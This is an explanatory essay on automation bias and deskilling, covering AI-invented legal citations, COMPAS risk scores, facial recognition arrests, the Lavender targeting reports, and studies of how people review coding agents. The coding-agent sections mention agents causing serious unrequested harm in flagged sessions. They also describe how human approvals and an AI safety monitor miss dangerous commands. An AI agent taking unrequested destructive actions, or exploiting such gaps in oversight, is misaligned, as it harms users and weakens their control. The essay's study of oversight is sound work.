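The database doesn't show what share of lawyers skip the check, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research. It also leaves out lawyers who check every citation and those who check nothing but are lucky. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Most involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to a lawyer and little idea how to look up a case. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

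The other side and the court are supposed to catch errors that the filing lawyer misses, and they usually do in the cases that Charlotin can count. But his database also includes people who were supposed to catch the errors. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI-generated material. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because the award relied on authorities that didn't exist.

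### Risk scores for defendants

Anybody who checks an invented citation can find the mistake, but the best-known fault in COMPAS, the risk-scoring program, shows up only when many cases are compared. Taddeo cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, COMPAS had wrongly classed 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of the white ones.

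A judge who sees one defendant at a time can't see this difference. Judges also get poor feedback on individual scores, because a defendant they jail over a wrong score can't prove it wrong by staying out of trouble. In the checking rule, d is close to zero even for a judge who reads the file carefully. ProPublica found the pattern by comparing the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them afterwards. A judge who always kept the program in mind could also have missed the problem, although Taddeo treats COMPAS as a case of "trust and forget".

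Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed that the program was biased. It pointed out that a higher-risk label was about equally accurate for black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the black defendants with that label and 59% of the white ones reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. Let b be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and h the share of reoffenders who get the label. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed that the share of non-reoffenders who wrongly get the label is then

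b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × h

About 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, and about 39% of the white ones. A program could be equally accurate for both groups in two ways: 60% of the defendants it labeled high risk reoffended, and it labeled 60% of those who reoffended high risk. It would still wrongly label about 42% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend, and 26% of the white ones. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program can't make both its labels equally accurate and its error rates equal unless it predicts perfectly.

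This doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. In these data, "reoffended" means "was arrested again", and the police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A court also has to decide which kind of equality matters more, rather than leave that to a company's choice of formula. The 45% and 23% are the program's error rates and don't measure how often judges followed its mistaken scores.

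### How often judges depart from the score

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that judges at first changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only a little, and over time judges returned to their old habits. If they had simply deferred to the assessment, the change would have been larger and would have lasted, so habit seems to have influenced these judges more than the assessment did.

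Stevenson compared one period with another, so other changes in Kentucky could have affected the result. A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran something closer to an experiment, using the case number to determine whether the judge saw a defendant's risk assessment. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*. Judges who saw the assessment went against its recommendation on cash bail in about 24.5% of cases.

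Judges' decisions matched the program's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw its assessment and in about 70% when they did not. Seeing the assessment therefore raised agreement by only five or six points, and the 75.5% figure alone would greatly overstate the program's influence. In the terms used in advice experiments, the assessment brought the judge's decision into line with the recommendation in roughly one in five of the cases where the two would otherwise have differed.

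Judges often override the algorithm's score, which suggests that they don't simply obey it, but this doesn't show that they are good at spotting its mistakes. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of that 90% did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. Telling every judge to override the score more often would therefore probably make decisions worse on average.

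People who check a program's recommendations and are willing to overrule them can also add a bias of their own. Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail for black defendants than for similar white defendants. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

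In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from a shop's security video with his driving licence photo. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and the case against him was later dismissed.

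Comparing the photographs by eye is a nearly worthless check on a software match. Suppose the police search a million photographs, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the thief for the software to return them. The search will return about ten innocent people. Even if the thief is in the database, the chance that a given match is the thief is only about 1 in 11. All 11 look like the person in the video, so a witness who compares faces is likely to pick whichever of them appears in a line-up.

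As with the Royal Majesty's chart, the second source repeats the first one's mistake. Asking where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been an independent check, because an alibi doesn't depend on what he looks like.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. According to her lawsuit, nobody had described a pregnant suspect. If that is right, the officers who came to her door could see strong evidence against the match and arrested her anyway. But they had a warrant and a witness's identification, so they may have thought the matter was settled. Automation bias could explain how the investigator treated the match, but not necessarily how everyone else did.

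The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches. Its journalists obtained records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested suspects without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". The records are better evidence of a habit of relying on unchecked matches than the wrongful arrests are, because they also cover cases where the suspect may have been guilty.

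Eight is surely an undercount. People can usually show that a match was wrong only if they have a good alibi or a determined lawyer, and somebody who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never appear in the statistics. On the other hand, nobody has counted the matches that officers looked at and rejected. The known cases show that police sometimes skip easy, effective checks, but not how often facial recognition is wrong or what share of officers trust it too much.

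### Targets in Gaza

In April 2024, Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, and the officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

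The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law.

The two accounts conflict on how much review took place, and no log of the reviews is public. The report is hard to dismiss because the officers spoke independently of the army and several gave similar descriptions. But six people can't show what every unit did, and a 20-second review could have followed earlier work by somebody else.

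According to the officers, the army approved use of the system's lists after checking a sample of several hundred targets and finding about 90% correct. If those figures are right, the system would have wrongly marked up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that a target is a man can't catch the error when the system has marked the wrong man, so d is near zero for most of these errors, however carefully the officer checks.

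Neville Moray's objection to diagnosing complacency hardly applies here. With one target in ten wrong and lives at stake, no plausible value for an officer's time would justify such a brief check. But if the officers are telling the truth, their commanders knew the error rate and decided that brief reviews were enough, so the officers' inattention wasn't the main failure. "Trust and forget" doesn't describe that decision well, because the commanders were aware of the errors when they made it. The people harmed by the errors had no say in the decision, so the officers and their commanders had much less reason to check than the stakes called for.

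### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by itself, running commands and changing files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but users could also let it run without asking. The software logs every approval, so it produces much better records than a courtroom or a battlefield does.

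Anthropic published a study of these records in February 2026, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does between messages from the user.)

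Anthropic interprets the shift as experienced users no longer approving each step, but watching for trouble and intervening when they see it. That would be a sensible way to supervise. Some of the shift may also just be users changing the default setting to one that suits them.

The interruptions are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, but someone who has turned approvals off can only object by interrupting. Turns may also contain more work when the agent doesn't stop to ask. If a beginner interrupts 5% of turns with 4 actions each, and an expert interrupts 9% of turns with 12 actions each, the beginner steps in once every 80 actions and the expert only about once every 133. Users who had bad experiences may also have left before becoming experienced.

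Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session with an AI agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People should check a system less as it makes fewer mistakes, so these figures are consistent with well-calibrated trust. But they would look the same if the engineers had grown complacent and were checking less for some other reason, such as boredom.

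Six months later, Anthropic tested how well people check the actions they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to perform an action. This rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

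The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably lowered the detection rate. That doesn't explain the decline as easily, because it was true from the start. But people who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner, so part of the decline could reflect who was still being tested at that point.

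A user who approves an AI system's requests with little or no checking is like a driver who confirms every turn on the screen without looking. The record contains dozens of human decisions, which would reassure an auditor, but most of them involved little or no checking.

Anthropic's auto mode has a second AI system do this part of the checking. The system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having both review every command would have stopped 943 and raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

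The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed. People and software thus tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked more harmless than others. Multiplying the two miss rates, as one could if the checks were independent, would have overestimated how many commands they caught together.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual users and teams. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes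 to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing the finished code

Someone who doesn't watch an agent work can still read what it produces. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year using AI.

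They did so in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes that became part of the product | 91% | 85% |

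Not all of the increase came from AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which allows for company-wide changes from month to month, is that AI use raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. This figure is still uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The number of changes at the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, the number of unreviewed changes increased about ninefold. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes each month without writing anything, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three.

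A silent approval is ambiguous in the same way as a judge's agreement with a risk score. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved the code without reading it carefully. He and colleagues can't tell which, but if the amount of code to review doubled while the number of comments stayed the same, many of the extra approvals were probably quick.

The figures show little sign of the increase in bad changes that one might expect if the company had lost an important safeguard. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, in the last row of the table, as essentially flat, though the share of changes that never made it into the product rose from 9% to 15%. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers also weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

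The flat reversal rate is evidence against a collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer of its faults, at least until something breaks. A security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. The rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because human reviews had never caught much.

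*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code on GitHub from 224 organisations that work on AI. It reports that people reviewed about 80% of ordinary code changes, and that the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, instead of each change, so a few very productive people may account for it.

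People who run many agents at once are the most likely to follow AI recommendations unchecked. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of these users' changes in the full sample, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, other people reviewed only about 50% of their changes. Agents therefore seem to have reduced the review of their work, but it was already reviewed less than everyone else's.

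*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes that a person and an AI system made together in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers were concentrating on the riskiest work. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four out of five agents received more comments on average than human changes, although developers accepted them faster. Reviewers may have commented more because they were looking harder, or because the agents' changes needed more correction.

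### Complacency, or another kind of supervision?

Managers have long inspected the result of a job instead of watching each step. Someone who reads an agent's plan, lets it work undisturbed and tests the finished program is still supervising in a meaningful sense, even though they don't know which commands the agent ran. In Taddeo's terms, this person trusts the agent with the individual steps but only relies on it for the whole task.

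If people are moving their attention rather than losing it, they should check more where errors are likely or serious. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's records, where users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to perform an action. Checking plans is worthwhile because a user can read one in a minute, and a bad one can waste an afternoon.

But a plan doesn't reveal a dangerous command that the agent decides to run halfway through. In Anthropic's experiment, the command appeared in an on-screen request that testers had to answer, and six in seven approved it. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Many users therefore seem complacent about individual actions, at least those who haven't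 replaced these checks with another safeguard.

Inspecting results instead of watching the work is safest when someone can undo a mistake. A company can reverse a faulty code change a week later, usually at modest cost, and a lawyer who looks up a chatbot's citations before filing loses nothing by not having watched it find them. Reviewing a sample of outcomes also reveals faults, such as those in COMPAS, that nobody could see in a single case. But a later review doesn't help someone the police have already arrested or the army has already bombed, and reading an agent's report doesn't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

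## Studies of what long reliance does to people's own skill

A person who supervises a machine must be able to recognise its mistakes. A programmer reviewing an agent's code will catch a security hole only if they know what one looks like, which they may have learned by writing such code themselves. If they lose that knowledge over years of delegation, checking the code again won't give the protection it once did.

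In the checking rule, d (the chance that a check catches an error) depends partly on the checker's skill. In the driving example, a check that caught nine errors in ten was worth 9 units. If the driver's skill fades until a check catches only three in ten, it is worth 3 units, and a driver who gives up 5 units for each check would do better to stop checking. Losing skill can therefore make it reasonable not to check, which removes the practice that maintained the skill.

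*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an existing skill after AI has done the task for someone for a long time. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, even efficient, but together they erode the skill. People who never learned the skill are a separate problem, which is harder to measure because they have no earlier performance to compare with.

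### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was the first full statement of this worry. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of other tasks, usually including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

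Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may overshoot like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over mostly when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

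Operators also need knowledge of the plant, which they acquire by acting on it and seeing what happens, and which they can recall quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs time to get a feel for what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

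Bainbridge's best-known point applies even when operators keep their skills. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A lawyer, for example, can look up a chatbot's citation in a minute. But the phrase fits cases where the only way to check a decision is to make it again.

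Bainbridge cited experiments on attention and on beginners, but no measurements of how fast operators lose their skills. In Parasuraman's 1992 experiment, handing over a task for ten minutes at a time did no measurable harm, but Bainbridge was concerned with much longer periods. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues used case studies from three fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted (*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, 2012).

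### Drivers' memory for places

Navigation is convenient for studying loss of skill because many people have left it to devices for years but can still attempt it alone. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They used detailed questions to estimate each driver's total hours with a navigation system, then had the drivers explore two virtual mazes.

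In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. They could remember where each object was in relation to the landmarks, or learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids", which resembles following a device's instructions. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so such rules led people the wrong way but knowledge of the layout still worked.

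Drivers who had used navigation for more hours did slightly worse on the first test with new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of the other maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in it (−0.26). These correlations are small. Navigation use accounts for about 5% to 7% of the variation between people. Heavy users took no longer to learn either maze.

Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 55 correlations between navigation habits and performance, including those from a later follow-up. Sixteen were significant, and all 16 linked heavier use or reliance to worse performance. Chance alone would produce about three, so the overall pattern is probably real, although many of the measures overlap.

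The evidence on decline comes from an unplanned follow-up about three years later, when the researchers invited everyone back but only 13 people came. Those who had used navigation systems more in the meantime declined more steeply on the second test with new pairs (correlation −0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). With 13 people, even correlations this large are uncertain. For map drawing, the researchers' own method gives a range of −0.79 to −0.21, but the usual textbook formula gives −0.85 to 0.12, which includes the possibility of no relationship.

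The results from the two parts of the study also differ in a detail. At the start, lifetime use was related to the first test with new pairs but hardly to the second. In the follow-up, use since the start was related to the second test but not the first. Dahmani and Bohbot think navigation use probably causes the decline, but they warn against strong conclusions, and their caution seems right.

*GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, combined 81 results from 18 studies. People who used navigation systems more tended to rate their own sense of direction lower (an average correlation of −0.25) and to know less about the layout of places (−0.18). Use of these systems had no clear relationship with success in finding the way (0.07, with a range from −0.28 to 0.41). About 69% of the studies in their wider review had a moderate or high risk of bias.

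Few of these studies measured a lasting loss of ability. Most of the navigation experiments tested people while they were using the device, and others tested what people remembered of a place they had just travelled through with one. Someone who follows instructions through a town and can't draw a map of it afterwards has missed a chance to learn that town, but might learn the next one perfectly well without the device.

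### Do poor navigators simply use the devices more?

People who get lost easily have a good reason to use a navigation system, and this alone would produce most of these correlations. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out this explanation by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings were unrelated to hours of navigation use, so Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that heavy users weren't making up for a poor sense of direction.

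That conclusion holds only if people know how good their sense of direction is, and in this study they apparently didn't. Drivers who rated theirs highly did no better in one maze. In the other, they learned faster but made more mistakes on the second test with new pairs. A driver could therefore have had a poor memory for landmarks all along, used the device more because of it, and still given themselves a high rating.

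For *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 people and tested 61 of them on learning the layout of a virtual environment. Those who felt more dependent on navigation systems did worse (−0.34). How often people used turn-by-turn directions was more weakly related to their performance (−0.23), and that relationship was not statistically significant. With 61 people, the difference between the two figures could easily be chance, though it is roughly what one would expect if feeling lost leads people to use the device.

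Participants reported using navigation systems less in places they knew, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. If these reports are accurate, even dependent users get some practice without the device, though mostly on routes where they need little skill.

*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that those who kept a navigation system as a backup in case they forgot a route did worse on one memory test than those who didn't use one. Drivers who used one for everyday trips to familiar places did not do worse. This looks even more like need leading to use, since forgetfulness seems more likely to make people want a backup than to result from having one.

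An experiment can show which is the cause and which is the effect by assigning who uses the device. Miola and colleagues describe one in which people used glasses with built-in navigation for about three hours a week over three months. Their ability to find their way didn't change significantly compared with a control group. But Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with a driving career. As they suggest, both explanations may well be true, with poor navigators using the devices more and then getting less practice.

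Navigating in the Arctic takes much more than remembering a layout. Inuit travellers traditionally use the wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars, according to research by Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs that Dahmani and Bohbot cite. The straight line on a satellite receiver is rarely the best route there, because it is drawn without regard to safety, and a traveller who relies too heavily on the receiver can die if it breaks down.

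This evidence shows what people could lose, but it doesn't measure decline. It also identifies the skill that matters most for supervision. A hunter who can read the snow can see that a route is dangerous, while one who never learned can only rely on the receiver. A driver, by contrast, can recognise a railway line even with a terrible memory for landmarks. The maze studies are therefore better evidence of whether drivers could manage without a device than of whether they would notice its worst mistakes.

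### Endoscopists before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a closer test of Bainbridge's argument, because a doctor needs the same skill to find a growth unaided and to notice one that an AI system has missed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, without AI.

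In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that 19 doctors did all of these colonoscopies, each of whom had done more than 2,000.

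Once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Doctors therefore can't have caused the fall by saving the patients most likely to have adenomas for the AI. But the fall is a difference between patients who came in before the AI arrived and those who came in after, and these two groups weren't randomly assigned.

Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a somewhat younger group would have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors had not changed. The researchers allowed for this, and HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. The raw counts give a 27% fall in the odds, so the mix of ages and sexes doesn't seem to explain the result, at least when the calculation divides patients only at the age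 of 60.

Other changes might explain the fall in the rate. The study ran from September to March, so the later examinations were mostly in winter, when workloads or reasons for referral may have differed. It had no comparison group of similar centres without AI to show how much the rate would have fallen anyway. With only 19 doctors, a bad few months for three or four of them could account for much of the change. The researchers also point to the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex.

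Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like after 2,000 examinations. In Scientific American, the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Their attention might return within days if a hospital switched the AI off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. A hospital could help distinguish the two by switching the AI off for a month and checking whether the rate recovered.

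Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told the magazine that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much AI lowers that performance until other centres report similar figures.

### Critical thinking in surveys and skill in tests

Research on office work relies much more on self-reports. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

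The survey covers effort on particular tasks, so it can't show that anyone's ability declined. A person who trusts a spellchecker thinks less about spelling but may spell as well as ever. The workers may also have been right to put less effort into the tasks where they trusted the AI most. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes the same limit in similar research, including a study in which Chinese students who reported more dependence on AI also reported less critical thinking.

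Repeated surveys of how people feel about their abilities don't show whether their skill has changed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three surveys, during which the share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The study treats low or falling confidence in solving problems and verifying answers as evidence of eroding skill, but people may lose confidence because they have become more realistic about themselves. People can also be overconfident. *A minimal dynamical model* reviews experiments in which people scored better on logic problems with ChatGPT's help but overestimated how well they had done.

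A better test is to take the AI away and see what people can do. *A minimal dynamical model* cites an OECD synthesis of studies that did this. Several found that people did better while they had generative AI, but once it was taken away, they did no better than people who had worked without it, and sometimes worse.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant that was available part of the time. They asked for help more when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the assistant was gone. But participants chose whether to ask, and people who are bad at puzzles presumably ask more. Comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help would avoid this problem.

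A trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which *Brainrot* (2026) reviews, assigned 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not.

The study measured skill and assigned the assistant at random, so its result is much stronger evidence than the surveys. However, these engineers failed to learn something new rather than losing something they already knew. *Brainrot* takes such findings as a sign that over-reliance raises the risk of cognitive decline, but a single session can't support that conclusion.

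People who have used AI may also do worse without it because they give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports both lower persistence and worse performance without AI. As with the Polish doctors, a poor score without AI could reflect less effort as well as less skill. The way people use AI probably matters too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the important difference is whether AI replaces the learner's own thinking or keeps the learner working. For example, a student gets more practice from asking why a proof fails than from asking for the finished proof.

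### If the tool is always at hand

Losing some skills does no harm. Hardly anyone can work out a square root on paper, and nobody needs to, because calculators are everywhere and almost never wrong. A rough estimate is enough to catch most typing mistakes. One could say the same about finding the way across a city, since a driver whose phone dies can pull over and ask somebody.

Bainbridge would accept part of this reply. She thought a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, so that nobody has to take over. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, and neither can a traveller on sea ice in a storm. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, even a well-practised person may be too slow. She concluded that the response must then be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the plant if this isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

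How often doctors work without the tool also matters. Suppose AI raises a hospital's detection rate by 4 percentage points when it is running, but doctors' unaided rate falls by 6 points because they have grown used to it. The hospital finds more adenomas overall only if the AI runs in more than 60% of examinations. A hospital that uses it in nearly all examinations could find considerably more, even if every doctor there became worse at detecting adenomas unaided.

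The reply is much weaker when the tool is available but wrong. Suppose a person working alone makes mistakes in 6% of cases. An AI system makes mistakes in 10%, but the person at first catches six in ten of them, so only 4% get through, and the work is quicker. After some years without practice, the person catches only one in ten, and 9% get through. That is worse than the 6% before the tool arrived, even though the tool was available the whole time.

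*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves in a mathematical model that AI can raise people's performance at first and still leave it lower in the long run than if they had never used it. In the model, people delegate more when AI improves their performance, and their skill changes with practice. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can also lead to very different results. The proof shows that a sensible response to short-term results can end badly, but not how often this happens in real workplaces.

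Whether a lost skill matters depends on who or what else would catch the tool's mistakes. A driver can get by without remembering the street plan, because he can still see a missing bridge in daylight. A doctor who no longer notices adenomas has no such check unless a second system or a colleague looks at the same images.

*AI as Teammate* describes practising again as a fairly straightforward remedy, in principle, for doctors who are out of practice. But trainees who have always worked with AI have no earlier skill to recover. If the hospital never tests them without it, their supervisors may not find out which skills they lack until the AI fails, and by then the supervisors may also have trained with AI.

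## Tests of ways to keep people checking

Researchers have tried to make people check automated advice by warning them, holding them accountable for mistakes, letting them see the system fail, and changing how or when the advice appears. Some of these methods change what people believe about the risk, while others make checking easier or harder to skip.

Measuring success is tricky, because a remedy that makes people follow less wrong advice may also make them follow less right advice. Suppose a remedy leads to w more correct decisions per 100 pieces of wrong advice, and r fewer per 100 pieces of right advice. It increases the total number of correct decisions only if the share of advice that is wrong is above

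r / (r + w)

Suppose a remedy makes people follow wrong advice 30 percentage points less often and right advice 10 points less often. It then prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the system is wrong more than 25% of the time. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, the remedy causes about 16 mistakes for each one it prevents. It could still be worthwhile if the 16 are short detours and the one is a drive into the sea, but we can't judge that from an experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice.

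### Warnings and instructions

A warning is easy to give and can change how often people expect the system to err, but the students in the simulator experiments followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even after being warned. Skitka tested stronger warnings in the study of 144 students working alone or in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Each crew also had one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others that they must. The rest learned that they must check, and also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

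Neither the prompt nor an order to check made a measurable difference. Crews who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 (43%) of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check. But they missed about as many unannounced events as the other crews did. When the aid misses an event, nothing happens on the screen, so even a trained person has no instruction to check.

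In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but a few minutes of teaching reduced errors of commission by a third, which is worthwhile. Nobody tested whether the reduction lasted beyond the session.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with advice from a language model. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in some versions of the task, but the methods generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people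 became more confident after wrongly relying on the model.

That result is a reason to test similar features before adding them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends statements about a model's limits, extra clicks at important moments, and fewer human-like touches such as typing indicators. These are easy to add, but each could make people follow all advice a little less. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when a message presented it as having values. It is hard to know whether that was an improvement, since a writing task seldom has one right answer.

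An instruction can also appear to work by chance. When Liu and Gao told language models to treat a code analyser's assurances as claims to verify, accuracy rose by 18 points on the first set of code but not on new code. They had tried eight ways of presenting the evidence, and the best of eight will often look better than it is. Most methods for keeping people checking have not been retested on new cases.

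### Making people answer for their decisions

Being held accountable gives people more to lose from a mistake. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their work in the flight simulator. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than those who did not expect to be held accountable.

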